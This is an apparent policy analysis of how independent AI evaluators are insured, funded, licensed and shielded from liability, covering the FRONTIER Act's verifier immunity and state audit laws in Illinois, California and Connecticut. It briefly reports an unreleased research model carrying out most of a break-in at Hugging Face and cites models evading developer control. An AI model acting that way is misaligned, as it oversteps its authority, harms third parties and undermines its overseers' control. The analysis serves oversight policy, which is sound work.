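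For now, insurers are moving away from AI. By January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover, according to Trout. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and through errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. An evaluator's own policy could therefore exclude its work. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

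If insurance were compulsory, a withdrawal by insurers could stop development. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability cover to dock at nearly all major oil ports. Iran's oil exports fell sharply when tankers carrying its oil lost access to that cover. Weil says that if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium, the system is working. That is right if the premium reflects the danger, but a premium may be high only because the insurer knows too little about the danger.

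### Audited AI insurance on sale in 2026

A small market already ties insurance to audits. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents. According to the assessment firm LRQA, certified companies have their policies and safeguards audited, and their systems undergo thousands of simulated attacks every quarter.

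The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain a policy based on the certificate, after more than 5,000 simulations, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. If 5,000 independent trials produced no failures, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.06%. That bound is useful for pricing frequent, modest losses, such as those from a voice agent that misleads callers, but it provides very little information about the risk of a catastrophe.

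AIUC has its own conflict of interest, because it writes the standard and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Bearing part of the losses would give it a reason to be strict. But the established insurer Beazley issues the policies, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, so AIUC's incentive depends on how much of each claim it bears. One of its investors is Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be awkward if AIUC ever assessed Anthropic or its competitors. Other insurers add AI to an ordinary technology policy without assessing the AI.

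### A common fund for evaluators

A pooled fund would be closer to the Gujarat system. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. At mid-2025 spending levels, that came to $10 million to $50 million per company. Even the lower figure would pay for about 20 limited audits at $450,000 each. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, set their minimum qualifications and rotate them between developers.

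| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays it | Who bears a new cost if it misses a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's trial system | Random draw | Central pool | The auditor, through lower pay, if a repeat check exposes the error |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, from the developer's premium | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy |
| Assessment fund | The fund | The fund, from developers' contributions | Nobody, unless the fund adds a penalty |

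The fund would remove an evaluator's reason to please a particular developer, but would give it little financial reason to be thorough. To address this, the fund could follow the Gujarat trial by paying for repeat checks and dropping evaluators that did badly in them. It could also buy liability insurance for its evaluators, so that victims with a valid claim could collect more than a small nonprofit owns.

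Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should start the fund. If contributions were voluntary, developers could stop paying after a series of harsh reports, so compulsory contributions would be safer. Funding alone would not give evaluators a right of access, which even METR lacks. In Gujarat, plants had to let in the auditor they were randomly assigned, and an AI fund would need a law giving its evaluators the same right.

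## The FRONTIER Act's immunity and licence rules for AI verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give some evaluators the right of access that METR lacks. It would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) and show it their unredacted records. If a model the IVO had assessed later caused a catastrophe, the victims could almost never sue the IVO, but the IVO might lose its licence.

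### Where the bill stands

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors. In September it was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that month that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act has apparently not moved since. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

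The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that the draft already required audits by IVOs and gave IVOs a liability shield. The director of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act gives that job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates this post. The bill also provides no budget for licensing.

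Most criticism of the draft concerned its limits on state AI laws, which more than 200 state legislators opposed in a letter. The sponsors narrowed those limits, but the bill would still displace new state rules on auditing frontier developers, such as those in Illinois. The sponsors kept the immunity for verifiers, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) does not mention.

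### What an IVO would vouch for

Only a "very large" developer would need an IVO. To count as very large, a company must have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. King, of the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* but points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion before earning any revenue and so escape the requirement.

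The developer would choose its IVO, which would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for the company's internal use of its models. An IVO assessing OpenAI in July 2026 would therefore have had to consider the unreleased research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

The assessment would cover only catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have acted in one of a few ways, such as helping someone develop a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

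Safeguards are acceptable under the bill if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill gives no formula, but the simplest reading is

anticipated benefits > probability of catastrophe × loss

A model with $200 billion of anticipated benefits would pass this test even if it had a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $100 billion. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves this weighing to developers when they decide whether to release a risky model, though ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* acknowledges that the government could stop a deployment later. The test would also make an IVO's opinion hard to prove wrong, because after a disaster the IVO could say that the benefits had justified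 the risk and that the disaster was bad luck.

### Records that would help to trace a failure

The bill would create much better evidence than most AI evaluations leave today.

| Duty | Deadline | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The IVO reports its scope, methods, the materials it reviewed and any limits on its access | At least every six months | Whether the failure was outside the scope, or the developer restricted the work |
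| The IVO's lead assessor signs a statement that the report is accurate and omits nothing material | With each report | Who accepted the conclusion |
| The developer replies to the recommended fixes, and the IVO gives a signed opinion on the reply | 14 days for the developer, then 7 for the IVO | Whether the developer ignored a warning |
| The IVO files a supplemental report if an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | 7 days after the IVO reaches that view | Whether the danger arose after the assessment |
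| An IVO carries out an extra assessment if the under secretary orders one | Any time, including after an incident | Whether a new assessment reproduces the old findings |
| The IVO and the developer keep the unredacted report and supporting materials | 5 years | Whether the evidence supported the conclusion |

The IVO must send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not veto a critical report the way Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review. But the bill does not stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft first, and "materials supporting the report" might not cover a draft containing a warning that the IVO later removed. Investigators need that draft to tell whether the IVO missed a problem or softened its findings.

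The seven-day deadline has a similar weakness. It runs from the day the IVO determines that its finding no longer holds, not from the day it receives the new evidence, so an IVO could take two months to reach that determination and still report on time.

Five years may also be too short. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland for longer than that, and French judges were still examining a 2004 audit in 2021. The bill sets a longer period for the report of a separate compliance audit, which the developer must keep for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to IVOs.

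Victims would see much less of this evidence than the government. The developer must publish each assessment report, but may redact trade secrets, security details and its methods of preventing risk. Federal officials can demand the full version, but the bill exempts their copies from freedom of information requests.

### How far the immunity goes

Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act protects an IVO from all claims, under federal or state law, for losses related to a catastrophic risk that materializes in a model it assessed. The IVO must have held a licence at the time of the assessment, but it keeps its immunity for that work if the government later revokes the licence. The wording appears to bar claims by the developer as well as by third parties, so a developer that had paid the victims could not recover part of the money from a careless IVO.

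The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct. The victim must prove the misconduct and its causal role by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (the PREP Act). That law protects companies and health workers that supply vaccines, drugs and devices during a declared public health emergency. Under its definition, a person must have acted, or failed to act:

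- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knowingly, without legal or factual justification; and
- in disregard of a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

A claimant must prove all three. The PREP Act states that this standard is stricter than negligence or recklessness, so an IVO that knew it was taking an unreasonable risk could still be immune.

Because the immunity covers only catastrophes, an IVO could face more lawsuits over a smaller disaster than over a catastrophe. The hospital group in the earlier example lost $40 million, far below the $1 billion threshold. Unless the attack had also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the group could sue a careless IVO under ordinary state law, although it would still struggle to prove that the IVO owed it a duty of care. If no one was hurt, an IVO could be liable for an attack that destroyed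 $900 million of property but not for one that destroyed $1.1 billion. The IVO might argue that even the smaller attack was "relating to" a catastrophic risk, and a court would have to decide whether the immunity applied.

Arguing that nobody could have foreseen the disaster would defeat a claimant's negligence case, because negligence requires foreseeable harm. A claimant might try this argument to avoid the immunity, since the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one.

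### Three IVOs after the same attack

Suppose criminals use a model to attack a group of chemical plants, killing 80 people and destroying $3 billion of property. The model gave them help with a cyber weapon, and they could not have found that help publicly, so the attack meets the bill's definition of a catastrophe. The developer's monitoring missed the criminals because they split their requests among many accounts. Officials conclude that the safeguards were inadequate. The consequences for the IVO depend on what it had done about this weakness in the monitoring.

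| What the IVO did | Its licence | Claims for death or serious injury | Claims for property loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer did not make | Keeps it, if it can prove this | Barred | Barred |
| Missed the weakness through carelessness | Loses it | Barred | Barred |
| Found the weakness and knowingly left it out of the report | Loses it | Possible, if the victims prove wilful misconduct | Barred |

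To keep its licence, the IVO that warned the developer must show that its recommended fix was adequate and that the failure did not result from any deficiency in its own work. If the developer never made the fix, the IVO could find it hard to prove that the fix would have been adequate. It would have a stronger case if it had tested the fix on a copy of the system. If the IVO concluded that the danger was imminent, it must also have told the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

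The developer might not have broken the law by ignoring the warning. The bill requires it to describe what it has done or intends to do about each recommendation, but does not itself require it to carry them out. The under secretary's regulations could add that requirement. Without such a rule, the government's main power is an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and supports the bill, said in a statement that it wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix known problems earlier.

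Suppose the careless IVO's staff read a summary of the monitoring system and never tested whether someone could avoid detection by using several accounts. The under secretary must revoke its licence, but the families of the dead and the owners of the plants still cannot sue it. Without the immunity, the families could have relied on the rule about physical harm that a judge applied to Underwriters' Laboratories after a fire extinguisher exploded. The IVO would lose its future business as a verifier, but its owners could keep what they had already earned. The bill does not bar its staff from starting or joining another IVO.

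The dishonest IVO found the weakness and removed it from the report because it feared losing the client. It broke the bill's ban on knowing misrepresentations and omissions, and its lead assessor signed a false certification. The bill sets fines for developers that break its rules but none for IVOs. Prosecutors might still charge the IVO or the assessor under the general federal law against knowingly making false statements to the government, because the immunity covers only claims for losses.

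The injured and the families of the dead could sue this IVO in federal court, but they would have to describe its misconduct before they could demand its records. The bill bars discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, until the court has ruled on any motion to dismiss. The public report would omit the weakness, so the plaintiffs would probably need help from government investigators or an employee of the IVO. An insider may be the only person who knows why a warning disappeared, and ARI criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

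Even with the records, the families might fail to meet the last part of the PREP Act's definition. Suppose the IVO hid a weakness that it knew had a 5% chance of leading to a disaster. That risk is serious, but a court might hold that the harm was not highly likely to outweigh the benefits of a widely used model. The families could reply that the court should weigh the harm against the benefit of hiding the weakness, which was only that the IVO kept its client. The bill borrows a definition written for medicine and does not specify which comparison applies to AI.

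The plant owners cannot recover any of their $3 billion from the dishonest IVO, even with a signed confession. Company auditors have never had this protection. Both *Ultramares* in 1931 and *Bily* in 1992 limited negligence claims against auditors but allowed outsiders to sue them for fraud.

In all three cases, the victims could still sue the developer, because the bill gives developers no immunity. The report from the IVO that gave a warning would be strong evidence against the developer.

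### Losing a licence without being at fault

The licence rule is much harsher than the liability rule. The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, even if nobody has been harmed. The IVO can keep its licence only by proving that it identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not making the fix.

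Of the six kinds of miss, this exception covers only a warning that the developer ignored. The IVO could not say that it had identified the failure if the developer hid the problem as skilfully as PIP hid its gel, or secretly changed the model after the assessment. Read literally, the rule would end the careers of careful verifiers as well as careless ones.

Suppose that, for each client, there is a 5% chance each year that officials will find the safeguards inadequate and that even a careful IVO will have missed the problem. If these findings are independent, an IVO with three clients has a 54% chance of at least one within five years (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Investors might hesitate to fund a business with those odds.

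Unlike a test of carelessness, the rule would not require the under secretary to prove what a reasonable verifier would have done, which is an advantage in a field with few settled standards. It would give an IVO a reason to look for problems that nobody had told it to look for. The IVO would also want to record every doubt, because a warning, unlike a favourable opinion, would protect its licence. The bill somewhat limits purely defensive warnings by requiring the IVO to recommend fixes that would work.

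Officials may be reluctant to revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in the field, though Fathom praises the government's power to do so. The under secretary must find every part of an IVO's assessment plan adequate before granting a licence, so revoking it could look like admitting a mistake, as withdrawing Vioxx might have looked to the FDA office that approved it. If there were only three or four IVOs, revoking one licence could also leave some developers without a verifier. Prosecutors faced a similar difficulty with the large audit firms after Andersen collapsed.

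The under secretary could avoid some of these problems with lesser penalties, such as a fine, a temporary limit on new clients or an order to retrain staff. The bill requires the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might leave room for a milder response to small failures. The bill would be clearer if it listed the penalties and reserved automatic revocation for failures that better work by the verifier would have revealed.

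### Compliance auditors and subcontractors

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act separately requires every "large" developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. A developer is large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. It must not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee must not depend on the result.

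The bill gives these auditors no immunity, because section 5(q) protects only an IVO that held a licence. Very large developers need both kinds of review, so after the attack on the chemical plants the victims could sue a careless compliance auditor but not a careless IVO. The auditor, whose job was narrower, could argue that it had checked only whether the company followed its framework, and that the IVO was responsible for judging whether the framework was good enough.

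A firm might therefore apply for an IVO licence even if it mainly wanted to do compliance audits. If it did both audits and IVO work for the same developer, it could argue that its immunity covered both, because the bill's wording protects an IVO against all claims over a model it assessed. The bill does not expressly forbid a firm from doing both.

The bill does not specify whether an IVO's immunity extends to its specialist subcontractors. An IVO could hire a group such as SecureBio to test for biological risk, and the IVO would remain fully responsible for the assessment. The subcontractor must "stand in the place of" the IVO and meet the same obligations, so a court might infer that it also receives the same immunity. If the court did not, the small group that ran the test could be liable for a mistake for which its much larger client owed no damages. The bill also does not address lawsuits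 against the lead assessor who signs the report, whereas the PREP Act expressly protects the employees and agents of the organizations it covers.

Evaluators that developers voluntarily invite to assess their models, such as METR and Apollo Research, would get no immunity for that work without a licence.

### Whether verifiers need immunity

King, Fathom and ARI do not discuss the immunity in their statements on the bill. The main arguments come from people who have written about auditors' liability in general.

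The case for immunity is that few organizations would verify frontier models without it. Suppose an IVO had a 1% chance each year of having to pay a tenth of a $10 billion loss. Its expected cost would be

0.01 × 0.1 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

which is several times what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost. Insurers are also excluding AI from many policies. Brundage and colleagues fear that such exposure would make auditors avoid the riskiest models, and the majority in *Bily* expected something similar of company auditors. Immunity could also attract new IVOs, so that the government could revoke a bad one's licence without running out of verifiers.

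That argument supports limiting what a careless IVO pays, but not protecting a dishonest one, because an honest firm does not need protection from liability for lying. The safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose would likewise cover only good-faith work.

The PREP Act is the closest precedent for such broad immunity. It goes further in one respect, because it protects the companies that make the products as well as those who assess or distribute them, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves the developer liable. But the PREP Act applies only during a declared emergency, while the FRONTIER Act's immunity would be permanent. Congress also set up a compensation programme for people seriously injured by products the PREP Act protects, although the programme has paid only a small share of the claims over COVID-19 products. The FRONTIER Act has no such programme.

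One argument against immunity is that victims have one fewer defendant to sue. This would probably make little difference to how much they recover after a catastrophe. If the losses were $10 billion and an IVO had $50 million in insurance and other assets, it could cover 0.5% of the losses. The IVO's money would matter more if the developer was bankrupt, or if the court divided the money among a few dozen badly injured people instead of all the owners of damaged property.

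The effect on carelessness could be larger. New Jersey's highest court argued in 1983 that liability makes auditors more thorough, and under the FRONTIER Act a careless IVO would risk losing only its licence. Suppose $150,000 of extra tests would cut the chance of revocation by one percentage point. The tests would save the IVO $200,000 on average if its licence is worth $20 million in future profits, but only $50,000 if the licence is worth $5 million, so they would be worth running only in the first case. The threat of losing a valuable licence can therefore provide much of the deterrence of a damages claim, without requiring a victim to prove a duty of care. But it does so only if officials actually revoke licences, while victims can sue without waiting for the government.

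King also relies on reputation and expects IVOs to compete by building a good record. But he predicts that developers will avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive. Thorough testing is often slow and expensive, so developers might favour IVOs that do less of it. Immunity would also weaken one benefit of the compulsory insurance that Weil prefers, because an insurer could not recover money from a careless IVO after a catastrophe.

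The immunity applies only when a catastrophic risk materializes, so it also doesn't protect verifiers from lawsuits over false alarms, which are among those they have most reason to fear. Suppose an IVO warns the secretary of commerce of an imminent danger, the government suspends the model for 90 days, and the danger turns out not to exist. The developer could sue the IVO for lost revenue, subject to any limits in their contract. Yet an IVO that carelessly missed a real danger would be protected if the catastrophe occurred. Lawmakers could correct this by protecting honest warnings, even mistaken ones.

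Congress has considered narrower immunity before. The American Medical Association's *6 reasons why COVID-19 medical liability shield critics are wrong* says that H.R. 7059, a pandemic bill the association supported, did not protect gross negligence or reckless misconduct. A similar exception in the FRONTIER Act would let victims sue an IVO that signed a report without doing the tests, while keeping immunity for ordinary mistakes. Claims for fraud could cover property losses as well as injuries, as they do for company auditors. Insurance for the remaining liability could still be hard to buy, so Congress might also need to cap what an IVO could owe for gross negligence.

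## Audit laws in Illinois, California and Connecticut

Illinois, California and Connecticut have passed their own laws on AI audits while the federal FRONTIER Act is still in committee. These laws don't give auditors the immunity in the federal bill, but they also don't set fines for careless auditors.

| Law | What it sets up | What the state can do to a careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Compulsory yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Nothing specific |
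| California, AB 1405 | A compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029 | Remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General |
| California, SB 813 | Voluntary state designation of IVOs, with rules due by 2028 | Suspend or end its designation |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | A pilot with up to five IVOs, from July 2027 to June 2030 | Suspend or revoke its approval |

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

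Illinois is the first state to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Its audit rule applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

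The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules on safety frameworks. Each developer writes its own framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must comply with it. The auditor therefore does not vouch for the safety of any model. If a framework requires a test of hacking ability before every release and the developer skips it for one model, an auditor that overlooks this has missed something within its scope. If the framework never required the test, the auditor could correctly report compliance even if criminals later used the model in a catastrophic attack.

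The same section of the act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with the whole section would also have to consider whether the developer's public claims about safety were true.

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material departures and recommended improvements;
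- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible;
- the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed;
- the names of the audit staff, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them; and
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The signature identifies the person who accepted the conclusion, as the engineers' signatures did at Brumadinho, but the act sets no penalty for a false one.

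All of the act's penalties for bad audits and false safety claims fall on developers. If a large developer commits a violation, such as breaking its own framework or having no independent audit, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In the example of the skipped test, only the developer could be fined. The state could also argue that a very poor audit did not count as the audit the law requires. If the state fined the developer on that basis, the developer would have to try to recover the money from the auditor under their contract.

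The act gives victims no new right to sue over a violation, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. They could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against the auditor, and the act might help them prove carelessness because it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". They would first have to establish what those were, and financial auditing standards would help little in judging tests of a model's safeguards.

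A lack of evidence could be a bigger problem. To protect its secrets, a developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking and stop the auditor from copying or keeping documents. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years, but the act does not require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers. In the PIP case, French judges could examine purchase records that TÜV Rheinland's auditors could have checked years earlier. An AI auditor might be unable to prove what a developer had let it see, which would hurt auditors who had done careful work and also victims trying to show that an auditor had been careless.

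It may also be hard to connect an audit with an incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but those reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the state's yearly summary will leave out names.

### California's register of auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency before they offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. A test of what a model can do, such as SecureBio's tests for biological risk, would probably not count.

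A registered auditor must not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, but it may accept a reasonable fee from the client. It must not audit its own work. This rule would have stopped Arthur Andersen from auditing the Enron deals it had helped to structure. The auditor also cannot assign anyone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit while at the client in the previous 12 months.

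People may not seek or accept a job with a developer while they are working on its audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version lets them apply as soon as their work ends, so an auditor who hopes for a job there still has a reason to be lenient.

The law has stronger record requirements than Illinois's. The auditor must list anything within the scope that it did not assess, along with any material gaps in its evidence or access. It must also keep its supporting documents for at least ten years, which is longer than PIP's deception of TÜV lasted. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and the law does not require either of them to publish it. The auditor also signs a narrower statement than in Illinois, confirming only that it conducted the audit as the law requires.

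If an auditor misses something, anyone can report the auditor for misconduct through the agency's website. The auditor may not retaliate against employees who report it with reasonable cause to believe it broke the law. The agency can choose whether to investigate.

Missing a danger is not in itself a violation. The agency would have to find, for example, that the auditor had assigned people without the necessary expertise or had ignored widely recognized standards, which the law requires auditors to follow only where suitable ones exist. A violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision. An auditor might therefore keep its registration after an incident by correcting the procedures that led it to miss the danger.

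AB 1405 sets no fines, so the Attorney General would need another law to punish an auditor. One possibility is the Unfair Competition Law, which California is already using against OpenAI. Its penalty is $2,500 per violation, so one careless audit would not cost the auditor much.

Removal would be more serious for an auditor with a lot of business in California. But the state has no general requirement for private companies to get AI audits, as the Business Software Alliance (2026) pointed out in a letter opposing SB 813. An auditor removed by California could probably still check compliance with Illinois law, because Illinois has no register.

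AB 1405 treats accountants who meet their own profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and reports. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing powers. An accounting firm and an AI testing group could therefore answer to different bodies for the same mistake.

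### How SB 813 lost its legal presumption

The 2025 version of SB 813 would have protected developers much more than the law that passed. It would have let the Attorney General designate private organizations, for renewable three-year periods, to certify AI models. If a model was certified when it injured somebody or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, though the victim could have rebutted this presumption with enough evidence.

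Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It would then have sold developers certificates that helped them in court. The bill was opposed by both the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue them.

A Senate committee stopped the bill in May 2025. When it returned in January 2026, the presumption was gone, and a planned state commission would designate IVOs. In August, the bill's author also removed the commission and instructions for the state to write safety standards. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that on 5 August an Assembly committee put the bill on the suspense file, where bills wait for a decision on their cost, and approved it eight days later. Both houses passed the final version on 30 August.

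Dropping the state standards may have made careless auditors harder to sue. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a mid-2026 version of the bill would have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". A victim could have compared the auditor's work with that standard instead of proving what good practice was.

As enacted, SB 813 provides that an audit following a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can tell the jury about the audit, but the jury can still find the developer careless. The provision covers defendants who develop, modify or use AI, so it gives auditors no defence. Someone who lost money because of a careless audit would still face the limits the California Supreme Court set in *Bily*.

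By 2028, the Government Operations Agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity. Missing a danger could be evidence of incompetence, but an IVO would not automatically lose its designation for it, whereas under the federal bill an IVO could lose its licence. An IVO that lost its designation could still sell audits if it remained on the AB 1405 register. IVOs must report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require them to report dangers they missed.

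### What a Connecticut certificate does in court

Connecticut has adopted part of the idea that California dropped. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each applicant must name the risks it will check for, define an acceptable level of each and explain how it will measure them. The department then sets the IVO's scope in a written agreement. If an IVO passes a model that failed the IVO's own published measure, the mistake will be much easier to prove than one in most current AI evaluations.

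A developer can use an IVO's certificate as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, but only if the harm falls within the scope the state approved. For example, a certificate covering dangerous medical advice would not help in a case about a cyberattack. The developer cannot use the certificate in an enforcement action by the Attorney General or a state agency.

Connecticut's act protects developers far less than immunity would. Immunity ends a victim's claim even if the defendant was careless, and California's proposed presumption would have made courts start by assuming that the developer had been careful. In Connecticut, the court or jury decides how much weight to give the certificate. Developers lose the benefit if they behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a fix that it required.

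The result for the developer and the IVO depends on why the IVO missed the problem.

| Kind of miss | Can the developer use the certificate? | Can the IVO lose its approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope | No | Probably not, unless its process was misleading |
| Tested too weakly | Yes | Yes, if the harm reflects a material deficiency in its methods |
| Hidden from the evaluator | No, if the developer materially misrepresented something | Probably only if its methods were deficient |
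| Introduced after the test | Uncertain; the IVO must have procedures for reassessing a materially changed model | Yes, if it broke its agreement on reassessment |
| Found but left out or softened | Yes, unless the developer was also at fault, for example by acting recklessly | Yes, if its process was misleading |
| Reported and ignored | No, if the IVO had required a fix | Probably not |

Connecticut's commissioner of consumer protection has discretion in all these cases and can also remove an independent verification organization (IVO) in the public interest. Weak testing is the worst case for victims, because a developer that was honest with the IVO can still use the certificate as evidence, even though the IVO tested carelessly. The IVO might lose its approval, but the pilot program ends in 2030 regardless.

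The act makes a certificate admissible "solely" in private claims for injury or property damage caused by an AI model, which could cause problems in lawsuits against the IVO itself. An injured patient suing an IVO could probably use the certificate, but a company that relied on a misleading certificate and suffered only a financial loss might not be allowed to introduce it as evidence. A court might avoid that result by deciding that lawmakers had only developers' defences in mind.

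### The stakes of a careless certificate

When a certificate protects a developer in court, a carelessly issued one may help a dangerous model reach victims and then make it harder for them to recover damages.

Suppose 100 patients each have a $2 million claim against a developer, with a 50% chance of winning. Their expected recovery totals $100 million. If the certificate lowers each patient's chance to 35%, the total falls to $70 million, so the IVO's carelessness has in effect moved $30 million from the patients to the developer. The patients probably could not sue the IVO for that reduction and would have to sue it over their injuries instead.

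The patients could support that claim by citing the court decision that let Allen Hempstead sue Underwriters' Laboratories over an exploding fire extinguisher. A Connecticut certificate resembles the laboratory's listing more closely than most AI evaluations do, because the IVO decides whether a model meets a set standard. State approval also gives the public more reason to trust the result. The patients would still have to show that the IVO's carelessness caused their injuries.

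The $30 million also measures what the certificate is worth to the developer. A developer would pay far more for the certificate than for a report with no legal effect, and it chooses which IVO to hire. This gives IVOs a strong reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's pollution auditors were when the plants chose them.

Lawsuits could partly correct this. A victim's lawyers would want to examine the IVO's test records, both to attack the certificate and to find out whether the developer had misled the IVO. So even if nobody sued the IVO, its work might get closer scrutiny in court than AI evaluators' work gets today. If the IVO had repeatedly certified dangerous models, juries might give its certificates less weight, and developers would have less reason to buy them. But the pilot is limited to five IVOs and three years, so it may not produce enough cases to have this effect.

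### Whether registration should come before standards

Business groups objected that California was creating an official class of AI auditors before anyone had agreed on what a good audit was. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust", Citizen Portal reported. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to SB 813 because it feared that customers and courts would trust a state designation even though the quality of IVOs could vary widely. The bill did not require an IVO to have minimum experience, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods.

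Those gaps remain in the enacted law, which leaves the criteria to the Government Operations Agency. The alliance also argued that companies would feel forced to buy voluntary audits in case somebody sued them. It asked lawmakers to specify that the lack of an audit could not by itself prove negligence. Lawmakers specified only that failing to meet a standard would not by itself create liability.

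The alliance would rather have companies manage risks and assess the impact of their own systems. That would avoid the problem of unqualified auditors but remove the outside check, which some of the alliance's members have an obvious interest in avoiding.

The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, called registration "a good first step" and compared AI auditors with the accountants who check company finances. The comparison partly supports the critics, because accountants had standards long before public inspection of their audits began. But registration could help standards develop. Each auditor must tell the state which standards it uses and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, and the agency will publish this information. Customers and researchers could then compare auditors' methods, and the agency could turn the best ones into rules.

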